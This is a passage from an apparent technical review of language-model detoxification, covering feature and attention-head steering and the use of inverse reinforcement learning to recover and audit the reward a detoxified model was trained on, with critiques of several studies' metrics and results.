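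Switching off a toxic feature reduced the average toxicity score by about 0.14 in GPT-2 Small and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma-2-2B. DPO reduced it more in both models. Subtracting the feature's direction at every token had a larger effect than switching the feature off. In GPT-2, it brought toxicity close to zero at the highest strengths, but at strengths of 1.5 and above a language-model judge rated nearly all the text incoherent. Gemma's toxicity score fell to 0.11 at the highest strength, and its text stayed about as fluent as before. The two models differ in both size and type of autoencoder, so the experiment can't show which difference kept Gemma fluent.

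Scores on standard knowledge and reasoning tests stayed roughly the same in both models, even though GPT-2 was writing nonsense at that steering strength. Goyal and colleagues suggest that steering had disrupted GPT-2's choice of words without destroying its knowledge. The result also means that benchmark scores can't replace a fluency check.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, intervened on attention heads instead. Earlier methods chose heads whose activations predicted toxicity well. CausalDetox scores each head by an estimate of the probability of necessity and sufficiency, which is the chance that toxicity would occur with a given feature and not without it. The estimate relies on a linear model and on a second network that infers influences the heads share, such as the topic. The researchers acknowledge that the estimate may miss the true causes if that network fails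 to capture these influences.

The table shows results on ParaDetox, with toxicity from Detoxify and fluency from a language-model judge whose top score is 2.

| Model and intervention | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, none | 0.475 | 13.0 | 1.47 |
| 36 heads, strength 5 | 0.364 | 13.4 | 1.37 |
| 72 heads, strength 10 | 0.011 | 29.9 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B, none | 0.310 | 9.4 | 1.83 |
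| 5 heads, strength 5 | 0.248 | 10.5 | 1.70 |
| 18 heads, strength 5 | 0.046 | 71.8 | 0.30 |

At moderate settings, toxicity fell by about a fifth and the text remained readable. When toxicity scores were near zero, fluency collapsed. Choosing heads by predictive accuracy instead gave slightly worse toxicity scores in both models (0.379 and 0.283). Two people rated outputs from Llama without knowing their source. Their average toxicity ratings were 0.240 for the original model and 0.184 for CausalDetox, a difference of at most three or four outputs in a sample of 60.

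Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the selected heads, which they describe as permanent unlearning. Without steering, this lowered Llama's score on prompts based on ToxiGen from 0.250 to 0.220. The training objective makes the heads' activations more predictive of toxicity, so that later steering can target it more precisely. This concentrates the information in known places rather than deleting it, and a 12% drop in the score is far too small to show that the model has lost the capacity to produce toxic text.

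Adjusting a model's neurons, autoencoder features or attention heads can reduce toxicity. When adjusting one of these works, it shows that the component can influence toxicity, but it is little evidence of which components RLHF changes.

### What internal evidence says about the learned objective

Output tests sample a model's behaviour on particular prompts, while internal studies can show that a model with clean outputs could still write abuse. They also help explain why safety training is often easy to undo. Yang and colleagues describe the harmful capacities as thinly masked and suggest that this may be a trade-off for preserving the quality of the language.

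But a surviving capacity doesn't show that the model learned the wrong objective. A model whose objective is never to abuse anyone still needs to know what abuse looks like so that it can recognise a threat. Goyal and colleagues argue that detoxification should preserve this knowledge. They asked a chat version of Gemma about the history of swearwords and the harm that slurs do. With steering, it answered much as it did without steering, but censored or garbled some of the words.

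The probes are also limited by their training labels. The words closest to the probe directions are mostly obscenities, and the training comments come from the same source as those used to train common toxicity classifiers. Lee and colleagues also used the probe to guide the generation of toxic training examples, so DPO was likely to move the model along the probe's direction. Toxicity may not be a single direction. Yang and colleagues split GPT-2's toxic vectors into three components, which corresponded to curses, milder insults and sexual terms. About three-quarters of the model's value vectors pointed towards at least one component and away from another.

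Most of the evidence on training concerns DPO in models of at most 8 billion parameters. DPO and PPO have the same ideal policy in theory, but they may reach similar outputs through different internal changes. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four pairs of models of about 7 billion parameters before and after training, using mathematics problems. PPO and GRPO generally strengthened the signals passing between components and spread them over more pathways, while the changes after DPO were weaker or inconsistent. Only one pair used DPO, and its starting model was different from the others, so the algorithm may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that detoxification with PPO makes the same small, scattered changes that Lee and Yang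 found after DPO.

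## Inferring a reward from a model's behaviour, and why the answer is not unique

Researchers can also study what a model has learned without looking inside it, by inferring a reward that would explain the text it writes. But many different rewards explain the same text, and some of them would be bad to train on.

### Working backwards from behaviour

Reinforcement learning uses a reward to produce behaviour, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works backwards from behaviour to a reward. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) defines the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. It describes using IRL to learn a skill from an expert or to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. Auditing a language model is closer to the second use.

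Ng and Russell describe the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes a reward of zero for everything, because every policy then earns the same total. Finding a reward that fits the policy is therefore trivial, but many rewards fit, so inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods need an extra condition to choose among them.

One approach is to restrict the form of the reward. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), give the example of driving, where it is hard to write down how to trade off different aims. They assume that the expert maximises a weighted sum of known features, so only the weights are unknown. Bou and colleagues keep this assumption for text. Their features are the numbers a language model uses to represent a continuation, and IRL finds a weight for each.

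Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, assumes instead that the expert doesn't always choose the best action but is exponentially more likely to choose better ones. A reward of zero would then imply completely random behaviour, so any consistent preference in the expert's choices rules it out. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a later version of this approach the most popular formulation of IRL.

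Driving involves a long series of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the problem for language models to a single step, a set-up known as a contextual bandit. The prompt is the situation, and the whole continuation is one action. The detoxified model serves as the expert.

### Computing the reward from two models

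RLHF suits maximum-entropy IRL well, because its ideal policy also makes better continuations exponentially more likely. The reward formula behind DPO therefore applies here too:

R(o) = β log(π_E(o|p) / π_B(o|p)) + β log Z(p)

where π_E is now the detoxified model and the last term is a constant for each prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, call the first term the model's implicit reward. Anyone with both models' weights can compute it for any text by adding up the log probabilities that each model gives the text's tokens and subtracting one total from the other.

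In the earlier example with three possible continuations, training at β = 0.1 with minus the toxicity score as the reward changed the probabilities as follows.

| Continuation | Baseline | Detoxified | Log ratio | β × log ratio | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 20% | 0.003% | −8.78 | −0.878 | −0.950 |
| Polite reply | 79% | 98.0% | 0.22 | 0.022 | −0.050 |
| Meaningless fragment | 1% | 2.0% | 0.71 | 0.071 | −0.001 |

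The last two columns differ by 0.072 in every row, which is the constant for this prompt. We can therefore infer from the two models' probabilities alone that the polite reply received a reward 0.90 higher than the insult, and that the fragment received a slightly higher reward than the polite reply.

*IR³* includes the factor β in its formula for the trained policy but omits it from the next equation, which solves for the reward. Without β, the recovered rewards in the example would be ten times too large. Their order and their correlation with the true rewards would not change. But training on them with the same KL penalty would be equivalent to training on the true rewards at β = 0.01, where the ideal policy writes the fragment 63% of the time. An outside auditor often doesn't know β and can then recover the reward only up to an unknown scale.

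An auditor who can only sample from the models has to estimate the log ratio. *IR³* trains a network on sets of five continuations, one from the trained model and four from the baseline, to pick out the one from the trained model. The scoring function that does best at this task is again the log ratio plus a constant for each prompt.

The formula recovers the training reward only if training reached the ideal policy. If it didn't, the log ratio is still a reward that fits the model perfectly, because every policy is the ideal policy for its own log ratio. The truncating model from the first section, for example, has an implicit reward that favours stopping early. A perfect fit therefore doesn't show that the auditor has found a simple or sensible goal. The log ratio measures how much training changed each text's probability, and the auditor still has to work out what the favoured texts have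 in common.

### What a reward learned from pairs contains

Most detoxification studies that use IRL infer the reward from preference pairs. Each pair contains two continuations of the same prompt, one from the detoxified model and one from the baseline. Patel and colleagues always treat the detoxified model's continuation as the better one. No person or classifier compares the two, so a rude continuation from the detoxified model still counts as better than a kind one from the baseline.

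To see what a reward learns from such labels, take two continuations a and b of one prompt, one from each model. The odds that a came from the detoxified model are

π_E(a) π_B(b) / (π_E(b) π_B(a))

The Bradley–Terry model sets the logarithm of these odds equal to the difference between the two scores, s(a) − s(b). It fits exactly when

s(o) = log(π_E(o|p) / π_B(o|p)) + a constant for the prompt

The best-fitting reward is therefore the log ratio of the two models. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) likewise states that if the score can take any form, training it on such pairs makes it rank texts by this ratio. A less flexible reward, such as a weighted sum of features, can only approximate the ratio.

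The log ratio reflects every difference between the models, including those unrelated to toxicity. Suppose training lowers the share of toxic continuations from 20% to 1% and also raises the share of very short ones from 20% to 60%. If length and toxicity are independent, the best-fitting reward gives a non-toxic text 3.2 points more than a toxic one and a short text 1.8 points more than a long one. The reward for being short is then more than half as large as the reward for being non-toxic, even though shorter texts were not a goal of the training.

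A recovered preference for short texts can have two causes. The classifier may give short texts lower toxicity scores, in which case the recovered reward correctly reproduces a flaw in the training reward. Or the model may have drifted towards short texts during training without being rewarded for it. The pairs look the same in both cases. econirl's *IRL Identification Boundaries*, a technical guide to what IRL methods recover, similarly warns that methods that train a classifier to separate an expert's actions from a learner's recover a ratio of frequencies, which counts as a reward only under further assumptions. In RLHF, the missing assumption is that training reached the ideal policy.

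Wiliński and colleagues found that training on such a reward can greatly exaggerate a small difference. They fitted a classifier to distinguish GPT-5.1's answers from those of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, using eight features: helpfulness, harmlessness, length and five topic measures. They then trained the Qwen model, already fine-tuned on GPT-5.1's answers, to write answers that the classifier scored as more like GPT-5.1's. The fitted reward increased with length, and the Qwen model's answers grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, although GPT-5.1's averaged 532.

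By the end, the classifier usually rated Qwen's answers as more typical of GPT-5.1 than GPT-5.1's own answers. Regularly refitting the classifier on Qwen's newest answers kept their length near 648 tokens. A language-model judge preferred the trained model to the original Qwen in 86% of decided comparisons with refitting, and in 58% without it. GPT-5.1 and Qwen probably differ in style far more than a baseline model and its detoxified version do, so this experiment may overstate the danger for detoxification. But researchers who recover a reward once and then train on it would not have the protection of refitting.

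### When different rewards fit equally well

Even unlimited data leaves part of the reward undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the reward of every continuation of a prompt changes neither the preferences between those continuations nor the optimal policy. This ambiguity is harmless if we use the recovered reward for training, but it can matter if we use it to compare texts written for different prompts.

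Suppose training removes all toxic text and changes nothing else. After a prompt that led the baseline to write toxic text half the time, each harmless continuation becomes twice as likely, for a log ratio of 0.69. After a prompt that did so 1% of the time, the log ratio is only 0.01. The same harmless sentence can therefore get different scores after different prompts. Patel and colleagues and Bou and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the reward depends only on the continuation, but the data don't establish that assumption.

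*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general account of this problem, known as non-identifiability. It groups all rewards that would produce the same data, since no amount of that data can distinguish them. Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is used for. If every reward in the group leads to the same trained policy, an auditor who only wants that policy can pick any of them.

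Skalse and colleagues also found that noisy choices can reveal more than perfect ones. Someone who always picks the better of two options reveals only which one is better. If the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, someone who picks the better option 73% of the time also reveals that it is worth 1 point more. This inference holds only if the noise has the assumed form, and they note that real data rarely follow such models exactly.

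The ambiguity is more serious when the data lack the cases that would separate two explanations. Suppose every baseline continuation in the data contains both an insult and the name of a minority group, and every detoxified continuation contains neither. The table shows three rewards that fit these data equally well.

| Continuation | Penalise insults | Penalise group names | Penalise each by half |
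|---|---|---|---|
| Insult that names a group | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Harmless, names no group | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless, names a group | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Insult that names no group | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

Every pair in the data compares the first row with the second, and all three rewards put the same gap of 1 between them. The pairs determine only the sum of the two penalties, so more pairs of this kind would not show how that sum is divided. IRL methods still return an answer, but it depends on something other than the data. For instance, a method that favours small weights would return the last column, because splitting a penalty evenly gives the smallest sum of squared weights. That reward would penalise a harmless sentence for mentioning gay people even if the original reward did not.

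Separating these rewards requires texts that contain abuse or the mention of a group, but not both. Harmless sentences that name a group are the most useful, because a model that has learned to avoid them has been damaged in a way an auditor would want to detect. The two features rarely coincide completely in real data, but abuse often mentions minorities, so they tend to appear together and their separate weights may be hard to estimate.

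An auditor with access to the weights can compute the log ratio of "My new neighbour is gay and grows tomatoes" even if neither model has written it, and compare it with the log ratio of the same sentence about a straight neighbour. A lower value for the first sentence would show that training had pushed the model away from mentioning gay people. It would not show whether the classifier had rewarded this or the model had generalised too broadly from insults. An auditor without access to the weights would need prompts that make both models write such sentences often enough to compare their frequencies.

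The ambiguity gets worse when a learned reward is used in new situations. Skalse and colleagues prove that if actions have different consequences in a new environment, a reward learned in the old one may be almost unconstrained wherever the two environments differ. Their proof relies on rewards that depend on what happens after an action, so it doesn't apply directly to a one-step choice. But a reward learned from prompts that mostly lead to insults can have a similar problem on prompts about minority groups, where the data may contain little evidence about the right score.

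### Measures of a recovered reward

Studies of recovered rewards use several measures, most of which compare the recovered reward with the classifier that supplied the original.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of single texts that a cut-off on the recovered reward classifies correctly as toxic or harmless |
| F1 | 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of flagged texts that are toxic and R is the share of toxic texts that are flagged |
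| AUROC | Chance that a random harmless text gets a higher recovered reward than a random toxic one |
| Pairwise accuracy | Share of pairs in which the detoxified model's output gets the higher recovered reward |
| STARC distance | Difference between recovered and original rewards after removing differences in scale and overall level |
| Retraining test | Train the baseline model on the recovered reward and compare the result with the original run |

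Accuracy and F1 both depend on the cut-off. Patel and colleagues choose the one that gives the highest accuracy on their training data and keep it fixed for testing. A useless reward can still get a respectable F1. If half the texts are toxic, flagging every text gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67.

AUROC needs no cut-off, and a useless reward scores 0.5. However, it can be high because most comparisons are easy. Wiliński and colleagues tested classifiers that separated GPT-5.1's answers from a weaker model's, with AUROCs of 0.83 for answers to adults and 0.91 for those to children. They then used each classifier to choose the best of 16 answers by the weaker model. A judge preferred the chosen answer to a random alternative in only 54% of decided comparisons for adults and 63% for children. They suspect that the 16 answers were often too similar for the choice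 to matter much. RLHF also depends on differences between one model's answers to the same prompt, so a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful training signal.

Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the recovered reward scores the trained model's output higher, can be too high. Suppose 20% of the baseline's continuations are toxic and training removes exactly those. In the other 80% of pairs, both continuations are harmless and come from the same distribution, so a reward that measured only toxicity would do no better than chance. It would rank 20% + 40% = 60% of all pairs correctly. A higher figure would mean that the reward also reflected other differences between the models, such as style or small variations in the classifier's scores for harmless text. The limit rises with the baseline's toxicity rate, so it depends on the prompts. *IR³* uses "pairwise accuracy" to mean how often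 the recovered and original rewards prefer the same text, so its figures of 84% to 88% are not comparable with the measure described here.

### STARC distance

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, designed a family of distances for comparing two rewards. Each distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. The calculation first removes the parts of each reward that don't affect this ranking, then divides what remains by its size so that scale doesn't count, and finally measures the distance between the two results.

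The general method also limits the loss from using the wrong reward. If a change to a policy improves the second reward, the loss on the first, as a fraction of its full range, is at most a constant times the distance between the two rewards. A matching lower bound shows that when the distance is large, some change of this kind always causes a large loss. In tests on 49,152 pairs of random rewards, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.87 for one version of STARC and 0.78 for EPIC, an earlier measure.

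Patel and colleagues use a simpler version for text. They score the same texts with both rewards, subtract each reward's average, and divide by the sum of the absolute values:

s = (r − r̄) / ‖r − r̄‖₁

STARC = ‖ŝ − s_true‖₁

Here ŝ comes from the recovered reward and s_true from the original. The absolute values in each add up to 1, so the distance ranges from 0, for scores that differ only in level and positive scale, to 2, for exactly reversed scores. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, a distance d would correspond to a correlation of 1 − d²/2, so unrelated scores would be about 1.4 apart and a distance of 0.7 would mean a correlation of about 0.75. Toxicity scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1, so this conversion is only a rough guide. An appendix to the same paper defines STARC differently, as a mean squared error after rescaling, which has no fixed upper limit.

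The simpler version subtracts one average for all texts, but the theory requires a separate average for each prompt. Suppose two prompts each have a harmless continuation with an original reward of 0 and a toxic one with an original reward of −1. A recovered reward that gives 0 and −1 for the first prompt, but −1 and −2 for the second, would train the same policy. Its distance from the original should be 0, but the simpler version gives 1.0.

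A small distance can also be misleading, because it is measured only on the texts that the researchers scored, whereas the theoretical guarantee covers all possible policies. If those texts include few harmless mentions of minority groups, a reward that penalises every such mention may still come out close to the original. Noise can also make equivalent rewards look far apart. When Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance in a simulated robot-arm task, two equivalent rewards came out 0.9 apart because random errors added up. The estimates still ranked the rewards in the expected order, so comparisons between methods are more trustworthy than the individual values.

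### The retraining test

The most demanding check is to train the baseline model again with the recovered reward, because, as *IR³* explains, this reward may match the original on average but differ on the texts that most influence training. Bou and colleagues compare the new run's curves with the original's for average reward, KL divergence from the baseline, and the toxicity of continuations on new prompts.

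How closely a retrained model appears to match the original can depend on the measure. In one of *IR³*'s experiments, GPT-4 compared answers from the original trained model with those from other models. It preferred the baseline's answers 18% of the time and the retrained model's 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected from identical models. But the KL divergence from the original trained model only fell from 0.046 for the baseline to 0.024 for the retrained model, so about half the gap remained. DPO on the same kind of pairs came closer on both measures, with 49.6% and 0.018, which shows that reproducing a model's behaviour doesn't require recovering an explicit reward.

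Skalse and colleagues note in *STARC* that when a retrained model does badly, the cause may be the recovered reward or the training itself. They add that testing a reward by retraining is expensive. Researchers can partly separate the two causes by repeating both runs several times with different random seeds.

A good result is also ambiguous if researchers measure only toxicity. In the example where every insult came with the name of a minority group, training on the reward that penalises group names would remove the insults too. On similar prompts, the retrained model's toxicity would fall as far as in the original run, so the model would pass the test. But it would have stopped mentioning those groups, and researchers would discover this only if they gave it prompts that call for a harmless sentence about them.

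## Maximum-margin recovery and its first detoxification tests

Joselowitz and colleagues say they were the first to use IRL to recover a reward from a language model trained with RLHF. They used maximum-margin IRL, which looks for a reward that scores the expert's behaviour above the alternatives by the widest possible margin. Their main results are good, but it is doubtful whether the most accurate rewards came from the detoxified models' behaviour.

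### How the method works

Abbeel and Ng developed the maximum-margin method for tasks such as driving. It has three steps.

1. Summarise the expert's behaviour as averages of known features, such as how often the car is in the middle lane.
2. Find feature weights that give the expert a higher total reward than every other policy tried so far, by the largest possible margin.
3. Train a new policy on that reward, add it to the list of alternatives and return to step 2. Stop when no weights give the expert a margin above a small number ε.

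The squares of the weights must sum to at most 1. Without such a limit, doubling every weight would double the margin without changing which policy is better. Ng and Russell's earlier method also penalised large rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that this penalty favours rewards that are zero in most situations.

When the procedure stops, some mixture of the trained policies has feature averages within ε of the expert's. The mixture's reward is therefore within ε of the expert's under any reward function with weights inside the limit. This guarantee covers only performance, and Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm may never find the expert's true reward function. That is enough for training a car to drive well, but an auditor wants the reward function itself.

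For text, Joselowitz and colleagues use

R̂(o) = w·h(o) + b

where h(o) is the list of activations that a frozen baseline model computes for the text o. Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b. Each pair has a non-toxic text o⁺ from the detoxified model and a toxic text o⁻ from the baseline. With x = R̂(o⁺) − R̂(o⁻), the loss is

L(x) = −x if x > 0, and −2x if x < 0

A pair in the wrong order therefore costs twice as much as an equally large gap in the right order earns.

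This loss has no lower bound. If the reward ranks a pair correctly with a gap of 3, the loss is −3. Multiplying all the weights by ten makes the gap 30 and the loss −30, although the ranking is the same. Training can keep increasing the weights for as long as it runs, so the size of the final reward depends on the learning rate and the stopping point. The written algorithm includes Abbeel and Ng's limit on the weights, but the loss doesn't. The settings listed for the experiments differ from both, with a penalty factor and minimum margin of 5 for the smaller model and 10 for the larger. The experiments may therefore have used a loss less prone to this problem than the printed one.

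The constant b has a similar problem. It cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, so the printed loss doesn't determine where zero should be, and a positive reward doesn't mean that a text is harmless.

The magnitude of a reward's values also affects the tests of robustness to noise. The reward for the larger model withstood stronger random noise than the reward for the smaller one. But rewards recovered from failed RLHF runs also seemed robust, which Joselowitz and colleagues attribute to values so large that the added noise was negligible.

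The experiments also seem to skip step 3. In each round, the program draws 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences from a fixed pool of 1,500, and the description mentions no new policy. This procedure is close to training an ordinary linear classifier, and it lacks the repeated refitting that kept answers from growing longer in Wiliński and colleagues' experiment.

### A test on template sentences

Joselowitz and colleagues began with 500 sentences of the form "The {entity} is {adjective}", half with toxic adjectives and half without. They fine-tuned Pythia-70M on these sentences, then trained it with reinforcement learning. The reward was about +0.5 for an adjective on the non-toxic list, −0.5 for one on the toxic list, and 0 for any other word.

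| Adjectives in 500 outputs | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 151 | 0 |
| Non-toxic | 217 | 499 |
| On neither list | 132 | 1 |

The recovered reward had a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.92 on the 500 sentences. These figures correspond to 229 correct detections and 83 false ones, with 79% of the sentences classified correctly. Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.40 on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers had added random noise to the training reward. If they compared the recovered reward with the noisy version, even a perfect separation of toxic from non-toxic sentences would give a tau of only about 0.5, so 0.40 would be a better result than it appears.

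The training reward favoured listed non-toxic adjectives over both toxic and unlisted words, so RLHF removed nearly as many unlisted words, most of them made up, as toxic ones. The recovery step compared only toxic outputs from the baseline with non-toxic outputs from the trained model. It therefore had no examples showing that the reward also discouraged made-up words. An auditor who selected outputs this way would have missed about half of what the training did.

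Adding toxic examples improved precision, which peaked at 0.77, but adding non-toxic examples to a fixed set of toxic ones reduced it. Joselowitz and colleagues conclude that a few informative toxic examples may be more useful than many similar non-toxic ones. They also report a precision of 0.64 with no toxic examples. The printed loss requires a toxic text in every comparison, so it is unclear how they obtained this figure.

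### Accuracy on Jigsaw comments

The main experiment used Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, already fine-tuned on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Joselowitz and colleagues took 1,000 toxic and 1,000 non-toxic sentences from Jigsaw's data and reserved 250 of each for testing. They report accuracies of 84.15% and 88.52%, although their abstract gives "up to 85%". Neither exact figure equals a whole number of the 500 test sentences, so they may be averages over several rewards.

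An appendix with detailed error rates points to lower accuracy.

| | 70M | 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Reported accuracy | 84.15% | 88.52% |
| Toxic test sentences classified correctly | 50.0% | 95.2% |
| Harmless test sentences classified correctly | 99.2% | 74.0% |
| Accuracy implied by these two rates | 74.6% | 84.6% |

The most likely explanation is the cut-off. The appendix appears to count every sentence with a negative reward as toxic, but the printed loss doesn't determine the reward's zero point. The average rewards support this explanation once their order is corrected. The text gives averages of 11.06 for toxic and 1.07 for non-toxic sentences with the 70M model, and of 7.10 and −18.63 with the 410M model. As printed, toxic sentences have the higher average with both models. But the next sentence says the 410M model gives toxic text large negative rewards, and in the printed examples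 abusive comments score far below polite ones, so the two labels must be swapped.

With the labels swapped, the 70M model gives the average toxic sentence a slightly positive reward, so a cut-off at zero misses about half of the toxic sentences. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the best cut-offs would give accuracies of about 83% and 91%, close to the headline figures.

The toxic and non-toxic labels may also be reversed in the description of the reward recovered after a failed 70M run. This reward classified every test sentence as harmless, for an accuracy of 50%. Its average scores were 406.15 for toxic and 407.34 for non-toxic sentences, with standard deviations of about 1. The gap of more than one standard deviation is considerable, although Joselowitz and colleagues see no clear distinction. If the labels are reversed, the reward scored toxic text higher, which would explain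 why a model trained on it became more toxic.

### Did the reward come from the model's behaviour?

According to the method section, the positive examples are the detoxified model's continuations of prompts, and the negative examples are the baseline's continuations of the same prompts. The data section, however, describes the training pool as 750 toxic and 750 non-toxic Jigsaw sentences. The printed test examples are clearly comments by Wikipedia editors, with complaints about deleted articles and Serbian history.

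If the positive and negative examples were labelled Jigsaw sentences, the detoxified model contributed nothing to the recovered reward, because the activations come from the baseline model and the labels come from people who rated online comments. High accuracy would then show only that a linear layer can learn to recognise toxic comments, as Lee and colleagues had already shown with a probe that required no detoxified model.

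The appendix on failed runs, however, is evidence that the examples came from the models' outputs. Joselowitz and colleagues blame the useless rewards on RLHF runs that hardly changed the toxicity of the outputs, which could matter only if those outputs supplied the examples. But the successful 410M run hardly reduced toxicity either. On RealToxicityPrompts, its toxicity probability fell from 23.65% to 22.16%. If these figures are the shares of single continuations that were toxic, even a perfect toxicity detector would rate the RLHF model's continuation as less toxic than the baseline's in only about 50.7% of pairs, counting ties as half. Such pairs seem unlikely to have produced the more accurate of the two rewards unless someone had first sorted the texts by toxicity.

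The paper describes the aim of its main experiment as learning from "perfect demonstrations". The good rewards may have come from labelled sentences and the poor ones from real model outputs, which would fit most of the evidence. If so, the experiment compared clean labels with noisy ones, and the method failed whenever it had to rely on a model's own behaviour. The published description neither confirms this reading nor rules it out.

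A reward inferred from a model's behaviour should reproduce the mistakes of the classifier used to train that model. The agreement figures imply that this classifier flagged 173 of the 250 toxic test sentences and 6 of the 250 harmless ones. The recovered 410M reward flagged 238 of the toxic sentences and 65 of the harmless ones. The two agreed on 72% of the sentences. Two detectors with the same error rates but unrelated errors would agree on about 70%, so the recovered reward reproduced very little of the classifier's pattern of errors. A different cut-off might reveal more similarity.

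Joselowitz and colleagues count it as a success that their recovered rewards matched the human labels slightly better than the training reward did. In an audit, this is a warning sign. A simple model can sometimes average out random errors in its training signal, but a more straightforward explanation would be that their method had access to the human labels.

The recovered rewards also behave differently from the original when single sentences are edited. When the researchers paraphrased a polite notice about deleting an article, the original reward rose only from 5.21 to 5.28, but the recovered 410M reward fell from 18.28 to 7.75 and the recovered 70M reward from 14.29 to 6.62. Both recovered rewards also dropped, as they should, when the researchers added abuse to harmless comments. But the added abuse was full of swearing, so a reward that only counted swearwords would have dropped too.

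### Training on the recovered reward

Joselowitz and colleagues then retrained the baseline models, using the recovered rewards in place of the classifier. The table gives toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts, and the results for the trained models cover 15 random seeds.

| Model | 70M | 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 12.38% | 23.65% |
| After RLHF with the original reward | 6.71 ± 0.37% | 22.16 ± 1.16% |
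| After RLHF with a good recovered reward | 6.15 ± 1.02% | 22.29 ± 0.55% |
| After RLHF with a poor recovered reward | 16.51 ± 3.24% | 23.60 ± 0.46% |

For the 70M model, the original reward cut toxicity nearly in half, the good recovered reward did about the same, and the poor one made the model worse. The good recovered reward's slight advantage over the original is well within the variation between runs.

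The 410M result shows much less, because the original run removed only 1.5 percentage points of toxicity. A reward with no effect would also have produced a model within 1.5 points of that run's result. The training settings may explain the weak effect, since the learning rate was about a quarter of the one for the 70M model and the KL penalty coefficient was almost three times as high. Runs by Bou and colleagues achieved stronger detoxification at this scale.

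The arbitrary size of the rewards also makes this comparison harder to interpret. The original reward was about 9 points higher for one polite notice than for an abusive comment, and the recovered 410M reward was about 45 points higher. With the same KL coefficient, the penalty would be only about a fifth as strong relative to the recovered reward, unless the training program rescaled the rewards. A similar final toxicity rate could therefore come from a different balance between reward and penalty.

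Retraining also can't show where the recovered reward came from. A linear classifier fitted to Jigsaw's labels should reduce toxicity when used as a reward, even if it doesn't resemble the objective of any earlier model.

### Sixty rewards that classify alike

Recovery ran for up to 60 rounds, and Joselowitz and colleagues compared the 60 reward models it produced. For the 70M model, eight of them classified sentences about equally well but had different weights. Three penalised toxic sentences more heavily, three rewarded harmless ones more, and two did best on overall precision. Seven of the rewards from the failed 410M run also performed alike but differed in their average scores for toxic and non-toxic text.

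Joselowitz and colleagues treat this non-identifiability as a strength because developers can choose the reward that suits their task. A children's service might want the strictest one. This makes sense for someone building a new model, but choosing the most convenient of eight rewards doesn't help an auditor find out what an existing model has learned. Bou and colleagues accordingly criticise earlier IRL methods for giving a single, overconfident reward or leaving the ambiguity unresolved.

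The eight rewards are also a poor guide to how much ambiguity there is. Some of the variation in their scores may come from differences in scale and zero point, which do not affect how a reward ranks texts. But rewards saved during one run share a starting point and training sentences, so they are likely to miss other explanations that would fit equally well. All eight could share an error, such as penalising harmless mentions of minority groups, and their agreement would make that error look like a finding.

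## Maximum-margin, maximum-entropy and failure-aware recovery compared

Joselowitz and colleagues tested only maximum-margin recovery, and it is unclear whether the models generated their examples. Patel and colleagues used pairs of model outputs to compare that method with maximum-entropy recovery and their own failure-aware recovery. Failure-aware recovery classified text best, but the version that needs no labels, the one an outside auditor could use, reproduced the training reward less faithfully than the simpler methods did.

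### Maximum-entropy recovery

Suppose someone shuffles one continuation from the detoxified model with one from the baseline. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that the detoxified model's probabilities are the baseline's multiplied by exp(R/τ) and rescaled. The temperature τ plays the part that β plays in RLHF. *IR³* uses Bayes' rule to derive the chance of guessing correctly which text came from which model. The baseline probabilities and the constant for the prompt appear in both possible answers, so they cancel and leave

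P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/τ)), where Δ = R(o⁺) − R(o⁻)

Here o⁺ is the detoxified model's continuation and o⁻ the baseline's. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability:

L(Δ) = log(1 + e^(−Δ/τ))

At τ = 1, the loss is 0.69 for a tie, 0.05 for a gap of 3 in the right direction and 3.05 for a gap of 3 in the wrong direction. It never falls below zero, so very large gaps on easy pairs can't offset mistakes elsewhere, as they could under the loss that Joselowitz and colleagues printed. Doubling both τ and all the rewards leaves the loss unchanged, so the temperature τ only sets the unit of reward. Patel and colleagues set τ to 1.

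This method works almost as well with one baseline output per detoxified output as with several. When *IR³* compared each detoxified output with a single baseline output, the recovered reward's rank correlation with the training reward was 0.86. The correlation rose to 0.89 with four baseline outputs and 0.90 with sixteen, but training with sixteen took almost four times as long as with four. Increasing the number of comparison sets from 5,000 to 50,000 had a larger effect, raising the correlation from 0.79 to 0.89.

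Patel and colleagues' maximum-margin method instead requires a gap of at least 0.8 in every pair. The two methods are more similar than their names suggest. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that if a linear score can classify every training example correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss gradually turns the weights towards the direction with the widest margin. So for a linear reward, lasting differences between the methods come mainly from pairs that no reward can rank correctly, penalties on the weights and early stopping.

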